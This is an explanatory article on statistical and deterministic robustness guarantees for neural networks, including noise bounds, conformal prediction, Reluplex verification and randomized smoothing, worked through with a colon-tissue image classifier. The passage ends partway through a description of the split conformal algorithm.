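# Statistical guarantees for machine learning: why they are cheap to compute, and their use in medical imaging, drug discovery and autonomous driving

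## What a statistical guarantee promises, compared with a proof

Machine-learning models make mistakes, and usually nobody can list in advance the inputs that will cause them. A certificate is a formal statement that a model has a stated property, together with the computation that supports it. A deterministic certificate proves that the property holds for every input in a stated set. A statistical guarantee uses a finite sample of inputs to bound how often the property fails. *SAVER* (2024), which presents a software toolbox for checking neural networks by sampling, distinguishes between asking whether the output meets a condition for all inputs in a set and asking how probable it is that the output meets the condition when the input is random.

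Ordinary testing also uses samples. He, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* that its weakness is where the test cases come from. Developers of robots and self-driving cars draw them from a simulator that differs from the real world, so a confidence interval based on them can understate the risk. The objection also applies to any statistical guarantee whose sample doesn't represent the conditions of use, so most of what follows concerns where the randomness in a guarantee comes from.

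### A classifier of colon tissue

The example throughout is a neural network that reads small square patches cut from scanned microscope slides of stained colon tissue. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) trained such a network to sort patches into nine tissue types, two of which are associated with colorectal cancer. For each patch, the network computes a score for every type and outputs the highest-scoring type. We measure computation in forward passes, where one forward pass is one run of the network on one patch.

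A developer could promise a hospital any of these things about it:

- **Pixel certificate:** no change of the pixels within a small bound alters the answer for this patch.
- **Noise bound:** at most a fraction ε of random disturbances alter the answer for this patch.
- **Coverage guarantee:** the network returns a set of types, and in 90% of future cases the set contains the true one.

### The pixel certificate

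Suppose the network labels a patch x "normal colon mucosa". Write F(x) for its answer and γ for the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The certificate states that

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ γ,

where the double bars measure the largest change to any single pixel value. All the pixels may move at once, in any combination, as long as none moves by more than γ.

Nothing in this statement is random. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Li, Xie and Li (2020) describe it as a contest with an adversary who knows the whole network and picks the worst x′ available. For each of the eight rival types, the verifier must find the smallest margin by which the true type's score beats the rival's anywhere in the permitted region. If all eight margins are positive, no permitted change can flip the answer.

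Such a proof cannot fail through bad luck or because of an adversary who stays within the bound. It no longer applies if an adversary exceeds the bound, if a fresh batch of dye shifts many pixels by more than γ, or if the slide sits at a slight angle under the scanner. The proof also covers only this patch. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out that nobody can tell whether the next input will be certifiable before checking it. Even deterministic robustness is therefore a matter of probability over the stream of patches that reaches a laboratory.

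Li and colleagues call a verification method complete if "not verified" always means that a harmful change exists. If the method is incomplete, "not verified" may only mean that its estimates were too loose to tell whether such a change exists.

### The noise bound

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, replaces the question whether a harmful disturbance exists with the question how common such disturbances are. The user first chooses a distribution of disturbances. It might be random pixel noise within γ, or the more lifelike corruptions that Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, applied to colorectal tissue patches: defocus, motion blur, and changes in stain, colour saturation, resolution and brightness. The robustness of the patch is then the probability

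PR(x, γ) = P(F(x′) = F(x)), with x′ drawn from the chosen distribution.

The failure rate is 1 − PR, which is at most ε under the noise bound. More generally, a failure rate is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution violates a given property.

Zhao's definition compares the network's answer for a disturbed patch with its original answer, whereas the formula in Zhang and colleagues compares it with the true tissue type. A patch that the network misreads in the same way under every disturbance therefore scores a perfect 1 under Zhao's definition and 0 under Zhang's formula.

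Read literally, the probability is a share in an endless series of disturbances, which nobody can run. The user draws some number of disturbed copies, spends a forward pass on each, counts the altered answers and states a bound somewhat above the observed share. That brings in another source of chance, since the copies may happen to be unusually kind to the network. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the resulting guarantee in the form

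P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

The confidence, 1 − δ, is the probability that the sampling procedure produces a true bound. If ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, the guarantee is that at most one disturbance in a hundred changes the network's answer, and the procedure used to reach that claim has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a false one. Since δ describes the sampling and the failure rate ε describes the network, taking more samples can reduce δ or tighten the bound, but it doesn't make the network more robust.

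The user limits the risk of an unlucky sample by setting δ, but the choice of noise is harder to defend. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses the case where nobody knows the true distribution of disturbances, which is surely the normal case in a laboratory. If the developer certified a model against brightness changes and the microscope drifts out of focus, the bound still holds for brightness changes but doesn't cover the blur.

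An adversary is a worse problem, because an adversary needs only one harmful disturbance, and a guarantee with any ε above zero allows for one to exist. *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (2023) gives an example with a very small network, where a formal check put the share of violating inputs at 0.00012%, roughly one in a million. Sampling can miss a share that small even with a million draws. A statistical bound of one in ten thousand would have been correct for this network, but it would not have ruled out a successful attack.

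Zhao replies that worst cases are a concern for security, and that in a benign setting it is enough to keep the proportion of failures below an acceptable level. This seems right for blur and dye. But deciding whether a setting is benign requires a judgement about people, which sampling from the network cannot provide.

### The coverage guarantee

Pixel certificates and noise bounds, in Zhao's form, concern whether an answer stays the same, while the coverage guarantee concerns whether a set of answers includes the correct one. The coverage guarantee usually comes from conformal prediction, which turns a model's output into a prediction set, the set of answers not ruled out. In an example from Kladny and colleagues, the set for one patch contains "normal colon mucosa", which is correct, and "cancer-associated stroma", which is not.

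To decide how generous the sets must be, the method uses a calibration set: labelled patches that the developer kept out of training and uses only to fix a threshold. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, state the resulting property as

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where X is a future patch, Y its true type, C(X) the prediction set and α the tolerated error, here 10%. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the truth.

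Here the randomness is in the data, both the calibration patches and the future ones, and the developer need not know the distribution of either. The guarantee does assume exchangeability, which means that calibration and future examples could swap places without changing their joint probability. Independent draws from a single source satisfy this assumption, and so do random draws without replacement from one archive. Roughly, the assumption fails if the calibration patches were shuffled together with tomorrow's and someone could pick out tomorrow's better than by guessing.

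The assumption behind the guarantee can easily fail at a new hospital. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) warn that the hospital may acquire images differently or, less obviously, see a different mix of diagnoses. Coverage can vary across tissue types, so a clinic that sees more of the poorly covered types gets lower coverage even if individual patches look the same as before. They propose recalibrating on labelled data from the new site, or reweighting the old calibration set if only the mix has changed and the new mix is known. The assumption can also fail within the original hospital. Patches from one slide share a patient and a stain, so a thousand calibration patches from three slides poorly represent the next patient's patches. The assumption also fails outright if an adversary selects the patches.

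### Access to the weights, or queries only

A proof about all pixel changes has to track their effects through the network. Some deterministic methods compute how far each internal value can move when the pixels change, and others translate the network into constraints for a solver. Both need the network's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. A sampling method only needs to submit patches to the network and read the outputs. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) requires only this kind of access to check whether a property holds for a user-specified share of inputs. The same difference appears in robotics, where, according to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), sampling checks treat a learned controller as a black box and bound how often it violates safety, while worst-case checks need known dynamics or extra conditions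 on the certificate.

Statistical verification sometimes requires access to a network's weights. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) divides it into white-box methods, which use the network's internals, and black-box methods, which sample the inputs. Zhao describes one white-box method, PROVEN, which bounds the network's output between two linear functions and then applies a probability inequality. Some of the black-box estimators he lists use a Monte Carlo technique for rare events, since plain sampling would seldom find a failure.

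A hospital that rents the tissue classifier as an online service can compute some statistical guarantees without the vendor's help. It can compute a noise bound from queries alone, and it needs no pathologist if it compares each answer with the network's own original answer. It can also compute a coverage guarantee if the service returns the nine scores and a pathologist labels the calibration patches. A proof that works through the layers requires the network's weights, which the hospital would have to get from the vendor.

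### What "95% guaranteed" can mean

A sales brochure could attach the phrase to any of the following claims.

| What the 95% counts | Claim about the tissue classifier |
|---|---|
| Disturbances of one patch | 95% of random disturbances leave this answer unchanged |
| Runs of the sampling procedure | The procedure yields a true bound in 95% of its uses |
| Patches that have a proof | 95% of the patches in a test collection have a pixel certificate |
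| Future patches, averaged over all possible calibration sets | The prediction set contains the true type 95% of the time |
| Future patches, given the one calibration set in use | The same, with a separate confidence 1 − δ |

The formula P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α expresses marginal coverage, an average over all future cases and all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, but a hospital has only one calibration set. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) notes that coverage varies with each calibration set and meets the target only on average. Kladny and colleagues object that clinics calibrate once and then treat many patients. If the calibration set is an unlucky draw, coverage stays below the target for those patients.

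A stronger guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the particular calibration set used gives coverage of at least 1 − α. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) gives its common name, a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a slightly more cautious threshold achieves it if the examples are independent draws from one distribution; exchangeability alone is no longer enough.

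A patient would probably like 95% coverage for her own slide, but *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls coverage for each individual case impossible. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, a method that kept this promise under every possible distribution would have to include each of the nine types in its set at least 95% of the time, whatever the patch showed. An average guarantee can also hide large differences between groups. Mehrtens and colleagues describe a hypothetical skin clinic where 95% of the patients are white and 5% are black. Coverage of 92% for the white patients and 62% for the black patients would still satisfy a 90% guarantee.

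Two methods combine features of a proof and a statistical guarantee. Randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of a patch, covers every change within a radius, as a pixel certificate does. But its certificate relies on random draws and so has a small chance of being false, which is why Li and colleagues count it as probabilistic verification. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that computes a guaranteed range for a probability, so its result is a proof about a frequency.

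### Valid guarantees on bad models

A program can have a valid guarantee and still be useless. One that returns "normal colon mucosa" for every patch has a pixel certificate at any γ and a noise bound with ε = 0, but it misses every tumour. A program that ignores the slide can have a valid 90% coverage guarantee if it lists all nine types 90% of the time and returns an empty set otherwise. Bensalem and colleagues make the same point about runtime monitors, which are programs that check each input and warn of likely errors. A monitor that warns about every input makes the network safe but useless.

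The size of the sets in conformal prediction does indicate the model's quality. As Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, a poor model gives large sets and an accurate one gives small sets. Set size indicates less when there are few possible answers. Suppose the hospital merges the nine types into "cancer" and "no cancer". For two classes, Mehrtens and colleagues compare two ways of including the correct answer in 90% of cases. In one, 80% of cases get a single correct answer, 10% get both answers and 10% get a single wrong answer. In the other, 90% get both answers and 10% get a single wrong answer, so whenever the system gives only one answer, it is wrong.

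They also warn against acting only on the patches with a single answer on the assumption that the 90% guarantee also applies to them. The guarantee is for all patches taken together, and conformal prediction controls neither how many sets contain a single answer nor how often those answers are right.

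## Theory: why sample size does not depend on model size

### Counting clean trials

The noise bound is the simplest of these guarantees to compute. Suppose a hospital randomly draws n perturbed copies of one tissue patch, runs the classifier on each, and gets the same answer every time.

If the failure rate is ε, a random copy leaves the answer unchanged with probability 1 − ε, and n independent copies all do so with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. A higher failure rate makes a clean run less likely still. The hospital therefore needs an n at which a network with a failure rate of ε or more would pass with probability at most δ:

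(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, or equivalently n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For 95% confidence and a failure rate of 1%, ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln 0.99 is −0.01005. The quotient is 298.07, so 299 clean trials are enough. For a failure rate of 0.1%, the hospital needs 2,995. When ε is small, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so 95% confidence takes about 3/ε clean trials.

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% increases the number of trials from 299 to only 688, because the formula depends on δ only through its logarithm. Guaranteeing a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. The same calculation, with each mile driven as a trial, gives the distance a self-driving car must drive without a crash before its record is meaningful evidence of safety.

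The formula contains no term for the number of pixels, layers or weights. Each trial yields only one bit, changed or unchanged, so the hospital is in effect tossing a coin of unknown bias. A network with fifty billion weights takes longer to run on each trial than one with fifty thousand, but it needs the same number of trials.

This only works if the developer fixes the network before drawing the sample. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 versions of the network on the same 299 copies and keeps one that passes. If every version has a failure rate of 1%, about fifty will pass by luck. To correct for this, the developer can divide δ by 1,000, which raises the sample size only to 986, but the formula now depends on the number of candidate networks. Training also selects from a set of candidates, but a much larger one, which is why classical bounds based on a model's performance on its own training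 data do depend on the size of the model. A fresh sample drawn after training avoids this dependence.

### Samples that contain failures

When some of the copies do change the answer, the hospital can use an interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. With k failures in n trials, the upper bound is the failure rate p at which a result of k or fewer failures would have probability exactly δ:

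Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summing over i from 0 to k.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. With k = 0 the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, which is the zero-failure bound again. For other values of k, a computer solves it numerically.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that anyone can work out on a calculator:

p ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The Hoeffding bound is much looser when failures are rare. With 1,000 trials at 95% confidence, the two compare as follows.

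| Failures in 1,000 trials | Clopper-Pearson upper bound | Hoeffding upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 4.4% |
| 50 | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Hoeffding's margin depends only on n and δ, so it doesn't shrink when the observed failure rate is low. A 1% margin requires 14,979 trials, whereas the zero-failure bound reaches 1% with 299 trials if none of them fail. But Hoeffding's inequality applies to any measurement between 0 and 1, such as the share of a lesion that a model missed, while Clopper-Pearson requires each trial to be a pass or a fail. Neither bound has a term for input dimension or parameter count.

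A hospital can also allow for some failures, but it must decide how many before testing begins. For a bound of 1% at 95% confidence, it needs 473 trials if it allows one failure and 628 if it allows two. If a tester sees a failure at trial 200 and keeps adding trials until the results look acceptable, the chance of ending with a false bound is more than 5%.

### Why exact proofs get harder as networks grow

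A deterministic certificate has to account for every input in the permitted region, and the network's activation functions make that hard. In a common design, each unit adds up weighted values from the previous layer and passes the total v through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, v). The unit is active and outputs v when v is positive, and is inactive and outputs 0 when v is negative. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a solver built around these two cases.

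In either case the unit is linear. If the state of every unit were known, the whole network would be one linear formula, and the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, could check whether any permitted input breaks the property. But different inputs in the region can put the same unit in different states. The verifier can split the problem in two, with the unit active in one half and inactive in the other, and then split each half again for the next unit. In the worst case n units produce 2ⁿ linear problems, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

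Katz and colleagues prove that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, which is a strong reason to doubt that any method can avoid the splitting in every case. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check and if every other problem with quickly checkable solutions can be translated into it. Nobody knows a method that solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

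The easy half of the proof is checking. If someone claims to have an input that breaks the property, one forward pass settles the matter. For the hard half, Katz and colleagues start from a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find true and false values that satisfy all of them. They build a network whose inputs are the variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

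y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if none is. For "not C" it feeds in 1 − C. The output adds up the y values, so it can reach the number of clauses only if some assignment satisfies every clause. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore be a fast solver for all such puzzles.

One step of the published proof needs correcting. Network inputs vary continuously, so the construction must exclude values between 0 and 1, such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues compute max(0, η − x) + max(0, x − 1 + η) for a small number η and require the sum to lie between 0 and η. But every x from 0 to 1 meets this requirement, including 0.5, where the sum is 0. Requiring the sum to equal η leaves only x = 0 and x = 1, and the proof then works.

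NP-completeness describes the worst case, and the problems that arise in practice can be easier. Reluplex postpones splitting. It lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the inconsistency, and splits on the unit only after five repairs. Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 prototype networks for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units. After the solver had split on about 10% of the units, tighter bounds often fixed the state of all the rest. Still, one property took about 1.5 million splits over the 41 networks on which the solver finished, and the solver ran out of time on the other four. Each network has only five inputs, so the difficulty came from the units. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to the convolutional networks used for images, also describes splitting as often avoidable but sometimes necessary for the search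 to end.

The solver's results aren't fully certain either. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would have been too slow. They checked the accumulated rounding error, but they acknowledge that these checks don't guarantee a sound result.

Incomplete deterministic methods avoid the splitting by replacing each unit's two cases with a single looser bound.

### What random trials miss

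Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider this insufficient because no finite number of tests can prove that a network has no faulty behaviour anywhere. They are right that tests cannot prove this, but if all 1.5 million encounters had been independent random draws and free of failures, the zero-failure formula would have put the failure rate below about two in a million at 95% confidence.

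If a failure region has a probability of one in a million, 1,000 random trials have a 99.9% chance of missing it (0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰). The hospital would need about three million trials for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. An adversary doesn't draw at random, though. Common attacks use the network's gradients to find the small change to each pixel that moves the scores fastest towards a wrong answer.

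Images have so many dimensions that a failure can be very rare under random noise and still be very close to the original image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each value produces a total change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of about 388s. If the boundary between two answers is flat and lies 4.75s from the image, only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. This part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation s, and it exceeds 4.75s about once in a million draws. Random noise of total size 388s therefore almost never changes the answer, but an adversary can change it with a disturbance about 80 times smaller, aimed straight at the boundary.

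Sampling cannot completely close this gap between the two kinds of guarantee. *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) states formally that the worst-case level of safety never exceeds the level that holds with failure rate ε, and that the two are equal when ε is 0. At ε = 0 the denominator ln(1 − ε) is also 0, so the required number of trials is infinite.

### Following the scores towards rare failures

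Better sampling can make much smaller failure rates measurable. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapt a technique called multi-level splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. (The name has nothing to do with the splitting of ReLU units.)

The method uses more than one bit from each forward pass. For the tissue classifier, let s(x′) be the highest score of any rival type minus the score of the original answer. A disturbed copy x′ changes the answer when s(x′) reaches 0, and a value just below 0 is a near miss. The algorithm draws a batch of random copies, ranks them by s and keeps, say, the top tenth. The lowest s in that tenth becomes the first level. The algorithm then duplicates the survivors to refill the batch and moves each one at random, accepting only moves that stay above the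 level and are consistent with the chosen distribution of disturbances. The top tenth of the new batch sets the next level, and the process repeats until the level reaches 0.

The failure rate is the product of the shares that passed each level. If the rate is one in a million and a tenth of the copies pass each level, the algorithm needs six levels. With 1,000 copies in the batch and 20 moves per copy between levels, it takes roughly 100,000 forward passes. Plain sampling would need about three million for a good chance of seeing a failure. The algorithm also returns examples of failures, which a developer can inspect.

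If the network has no failures, the levels rise slowly but never reach 0. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold, and report a failure rate of zero. They acknowledge that the method then gives only a statistical estimate that no violation exists.

The estimate also lacks the kind of bound that 299 clean trials provide. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, decided against using the method because it appeared to lack formal high-probability guarantees. It could plausibly miss a small cluster of failures surrounded by inputs with comfortable margins, because the algorithm relies on the scores to guide it towards failures and those scores would give no guidance. Rare-event sampling thus reduces the computation needed to search for rare failures, but an adversary with a better search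 can still find one that it missed.

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses multi-level splitting to estimate robustness over a whole distribution of inputs. Its algorithm runs the splitting on some of the sampled inputs and fits a linear model that relates the results to the average and spread of the margins under ordinary noise. It then uses the model to predict the local risks that go into the final figure. This saves computation, but a poor linear fit can add error.

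### A worst-case radius from random draws

The calculation with the flat boundary also works in reverse. If Gaussian noise crosses a flat boundary only once in a million draws, the boundary must be 4.75 standard deviations away, and no shorter step can cross it. Random draws would therefore give a worst-case guarantee. Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but Cohen and colleagues showed that the guarantee still holds if the hospital uses a different classifier.

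Let f be the original network, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g takes a vote over copies of the patch with Gaussian noise:

g(x) = the type c with the highest P(f(x + z) = c), where z ~ N(0, σ²I).

The notation N(0, σ²I) means independent noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel value. The user chooses one σ for all patches.

Suppose f returns "normal colon mucosa" for at least a share p of the noisy copies of x, where p is above one half. An adversary then changes the patch by v, so the noisy copies are centred on x + v instead of x. The answer of g does not change if f still returns "normal" for more than half of the noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues ask how far this share could fall if p is all we know about f.

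It helps to imagine an opponent who designs f to make it fall as far as possible. The opponent must label enough points "normal" to hold a share p of the original cloud, and wants those points to hold as little as possible of the shifted one. The best points for this purpose are those where the shifted cloud is thin relative to the original. For two Gaussian clouds with the same σ, the ratio of the densities at a point x′ is

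exp[(v·(x′ − x) − ‖v‖²/2) / σ²],

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. The ratio depends on how far x′ lies in the direction of v and on nothing else. So the opponent labels points "normal" starting from the side furthest from the adversary's move, and stops at a flat boundary at right angles to v. The worst possible network is the one with the flat boundary.

Write Φ(t) for the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. To hold a share p of the original cloud, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The shift brings the centre of the cloud closer to it by ‖v‖, and the vote for "normal" becomes

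Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖v‖/σ).

This is above one half exactly when ‖v‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p), so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p). The same reasoning underlies the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which identifies the best test between two hypotheses by ranking outcomes according to their likelihood ratio.

The first certificates of this kind, which Cohen and colleagues credit to others, guaranteed a smaller radius than the vote share justified. Cohen and colleagues' radius cannot be increased without more information about f, because for any longer shift, some network with the same vote share would change its smoothed answer. When there are more than two types and q is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p) if q = 1 − p.

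This is consistent with the NP-completeness result, because that result concerns the network f and the certificate applies to g. Averaging over the noise removes the thin spikes in f's boundary that make exact verification hard, but f may still have an adversarial input right next to x.

### The certification algorithm

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the algorithm estimates it by sampling:

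1. The user chooses the noise level σ, the tolerated error δ and two sample sizes. Cohen and colleagues normally used δ = 0.001, with 100 draws for the first sample and 100,000 for the second.
2. The algorithm runs f on the first sample of noisy copies and takes the most frequent answer as its guess at what g returns.
3. It runs f on the second, fresh sample and counts how often the guessed answer appears.
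4. From this count it computes a one-sided binomial lower bound on p that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
5. If the lower bound is above one half, it returns the guessed answer with the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains.

The second sample must be fresh because the winning answer's share of the votes in the first sample tends to overstate how often the model gives that answer. For the same reason, a developer can't use one set of trials both to choose among 1,000 versions and to test the chosen one.

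Suppose that all 100,000 copies in the second sample get the same answer. The zero-failure formula then gives p ≥ 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, so the radius is about 3.8σ. This is the largest radius that 100,000 draws can give, even if f returns the same answer for every possible image and the true radius is infinite. The maximum increases very slowly with more draws.

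| Unanimous draws (δ = 0.001) | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

A little disagreement reduces the radius more than a tenfold cut in the number of draws does. If 1,000 of the 100,000 copies get a different answer, the lower bound on p is about 0.989 and the radius falls to 2.29σ.

The user can get a larger radius by raising σ, but then f has to recognise noisier images, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, their 2019 smoothed classifiers had an ordinary accuracy of 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

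A hospital that wants to rely on the certificate must deploy g, which takes many forward passes per patch. Predicting without a radius takes far fewer than 100,000 passes. On ordinary images, the ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.25 abstained 12% of the time with 100 passes and 1% of the time with 10,000. An adversary who can't change g's answer may still be able to bring the vote close to a tie and make the system abstain much more often.

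The error δ applies to each patch separately. A laboratory that certifies 10,000 patches at δ = 0.001 could issue up to ten false certificates on average, without knowing which ones are false.

### Per-pixel bounds in high dimension

The smoothing radius σΦ⁻¹(p) limits the total length of the change, while the pixel certificate described earlier allows every pixel to move by up to γ at once. If all d values in an image move by γ, the total length is γ√d, so a radius of R covers a per-pixel bound of only γ = R/√d. For a given R, this bound shrinks as the image gets larger, even though the radius formula has no term for the number of pixels. The simple count of clean trials has no such dependence on image size.

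With 100,000 unanimous draws at σ = 0.25 and pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the radius is about 0.95. For an image with 150,528 values, √d is 388 and γ is 0.0025. This is about 0.6 of a level on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, less than the smallest change a digital image can record. For an image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, γ is about 4.4 levels at the same radius. Cohen and colleagues note that a radius of 1 allows one value to change by 255 levels, 100 values by 25 levels each, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

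A sharper proof would not help as long as the method uses only the vote share of f under Gaussian noise. Cohen and colleagues show that the changes the method can certify then form exactly a ball, while a per-pixel bound allows a cube of changes. Unless the ball contains the whole cube, the cube's corners lie outside it, and some network with the same vote share gives a different smoothed answer at those corners.

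They also argue that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise before their content disappears, so the user can raise σ along with the image size, which increases the radius R. But if an image with four times as many pixels along each side tolerates four times as much noise, R and √d both grow fourfold, and γ does not change.

Other kinds of noise may suit other kinds of change, as Cohen and colleagues suspected in 2019. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later methods that use asymmetric noise to certify regions longer in some directions than in others, and mentions a series of negative results on randomized smoothing. For the tissue classifier, Gaussian smoothing makes sense if the hospital fears large changes to a few pixels, but it is a poor fit for slight changes spread over the whole slide.

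### From one patch to the whole distribution

Each noise bound and radius so far applies to a single patch, but a hospital also wants to know how robust the classifier will be on the patches it sees next year. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, ICML 2025) gives a guarantee about unseen patches from a sample whose size does not depend on the input dimension, the number of classes or the learning algorithm.

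A classifier can't be robust at every possible input. If it gives two different answers, there must be a boundary between them, and inputs next to the boundary are never robust. The guarantee therefore covers only patches with a softmax score of at least κ, where the softmax score is a number between 0 and 1 that the network attaches to its answer. It bounds how often such a patch has a differently classified input closer than a distance ρ.

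For one pair of ρ and κ chosen in advance, counting clean trials would be enough. Blohm and colleagues want a single sample that works for every pair at once, so that the user can look up the right distance for any score afterwards. The developer with 1,000 versions had the same problem, but here there are infinitely many pairs, and δ can't be divided among them.

Their solution first reduces each patch to two numbers, its robustness distance and its score. When the patches are plotted on a plane, the counterexamples for a given pair (ρ, κ) fill a corner region where the distance is below ρ and the score is at least κ. An ε-net is a sample that contains at least one point from every such region whose probability is ε or more. So if a corner region contains no points from an ε-net, its probability is below ε.

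How large a random sample must be to form an ε-net depends on how flexible the regions are. Learning theory measures this by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points from which the regions can pick out every possible subset. For the corner regions it is 2. Writing D for this dimension, a sample of size n is an ε-net with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ (2 / (ε ln 2)) × [ln(1/δ) + D ln(2n) − ln(1 − e^(−nε/8))].

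Since n appears on both sides, a computer finds the smallest n that works. The dimension D is that of the corner regions in the plane, and it is 2 regardless of the number of pixels in the patch or weights in the network.

In one set of experiments, Blohm and colleagues chose ε = 0.0001 and an overall δ of 0.01, half of which they reserved for a separate bound on the scores. This required 989,534 samples. For a single pair fixed in advance, the zero-failure formula with the same ε and the remaining δ of 0.005 gives about 53,000, so choosing the pair afterwards takes nearly nineteen times as many samples.

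The guarantee is also weaker than ε = 0.0001 suggests. A score threshold too high for any patch to reach would have no counterexamples, so the method requires at least a minimum share of patches, p_min, to reach the threshold. Among those patches, the failure rate is below ε/p_min. With p_min = 0.01, nearly a million samples give a bound of 1%.

Blohm and colleagues extend the theorem to the case where the sample comes from a slightly different distribution. If no event differs in probability by more than Λ between the two distributions, the bound becomes (ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ). With their settings, a Λ of 0.001 raises the bound from 1% to about 12%, and a Λ of 0.005 raises it above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

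This matters because Blohm and colleagues didn't have a million independent images. They added Gaussian noise to the images in a validation set and sampled from the result. The test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 of 230 runs on 40 networks. Blohm and colleagues trace many of the 19 exceptions to particular validation sets that may not have matched the test data. Excluding those sets leaves 5 exceptions in 180 runs, or 2.8%, compared with a δ of 1%. That is fairly good agreement given how rough the sampling was.

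For every sampled patch, the method needs the distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. Blohm and colleagues call the tool that supplies this distance a local robustness oracle. A complete verifier can compute the distance to any desired precision, but every call then requires solving an instance of the NP-complete problem. They tried one such tool, Marabou, and found it too demanding for repeated experiments. An incomplete verifier gives a distance within which the network's answer provably can't change. This may be shorter than the true distance, so the final guarantee is still valid but may be more conservative than necessary. They used an incomplete verifier on networks for recognising handwritten digits, the larger of which had about 1.7 million parameters.

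For their largest network, with about 9.5 million parameters, they used an attack as the oracle. An attack returns the closest counterexample it finds, but a closer one may exist, so its distance is only an upper bound on the true one. The theorem still holds, but only for the distances the oracle returns. It bounds how often the same attack would find a closer counterexample on a new image, and a stronger attack might find one more often.

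## Theory: guarantees from held-out examples

Coverage guarantees usually come from conformal prediction. The sample size it needs also does not depend on the size of the network, but the patches in the sample must be labelled.

### The split conformal algorithm

Vovk, Gammerman and their collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s. Split conformal prediction, the version most people now use, dates from 2002 and takes little computation. It starts from a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly a candidate answer fits the model's output for an input. For the tissue classifier, a simple score is 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the candidate type. If the network gives "stroma" a probability of 0.25, stroma scores 0.75.

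1. The developer trains the network on one part of the labelled patches and then leaves it alone.
2. The developer runs it on each of the n calibration patches and records the score of the true type.
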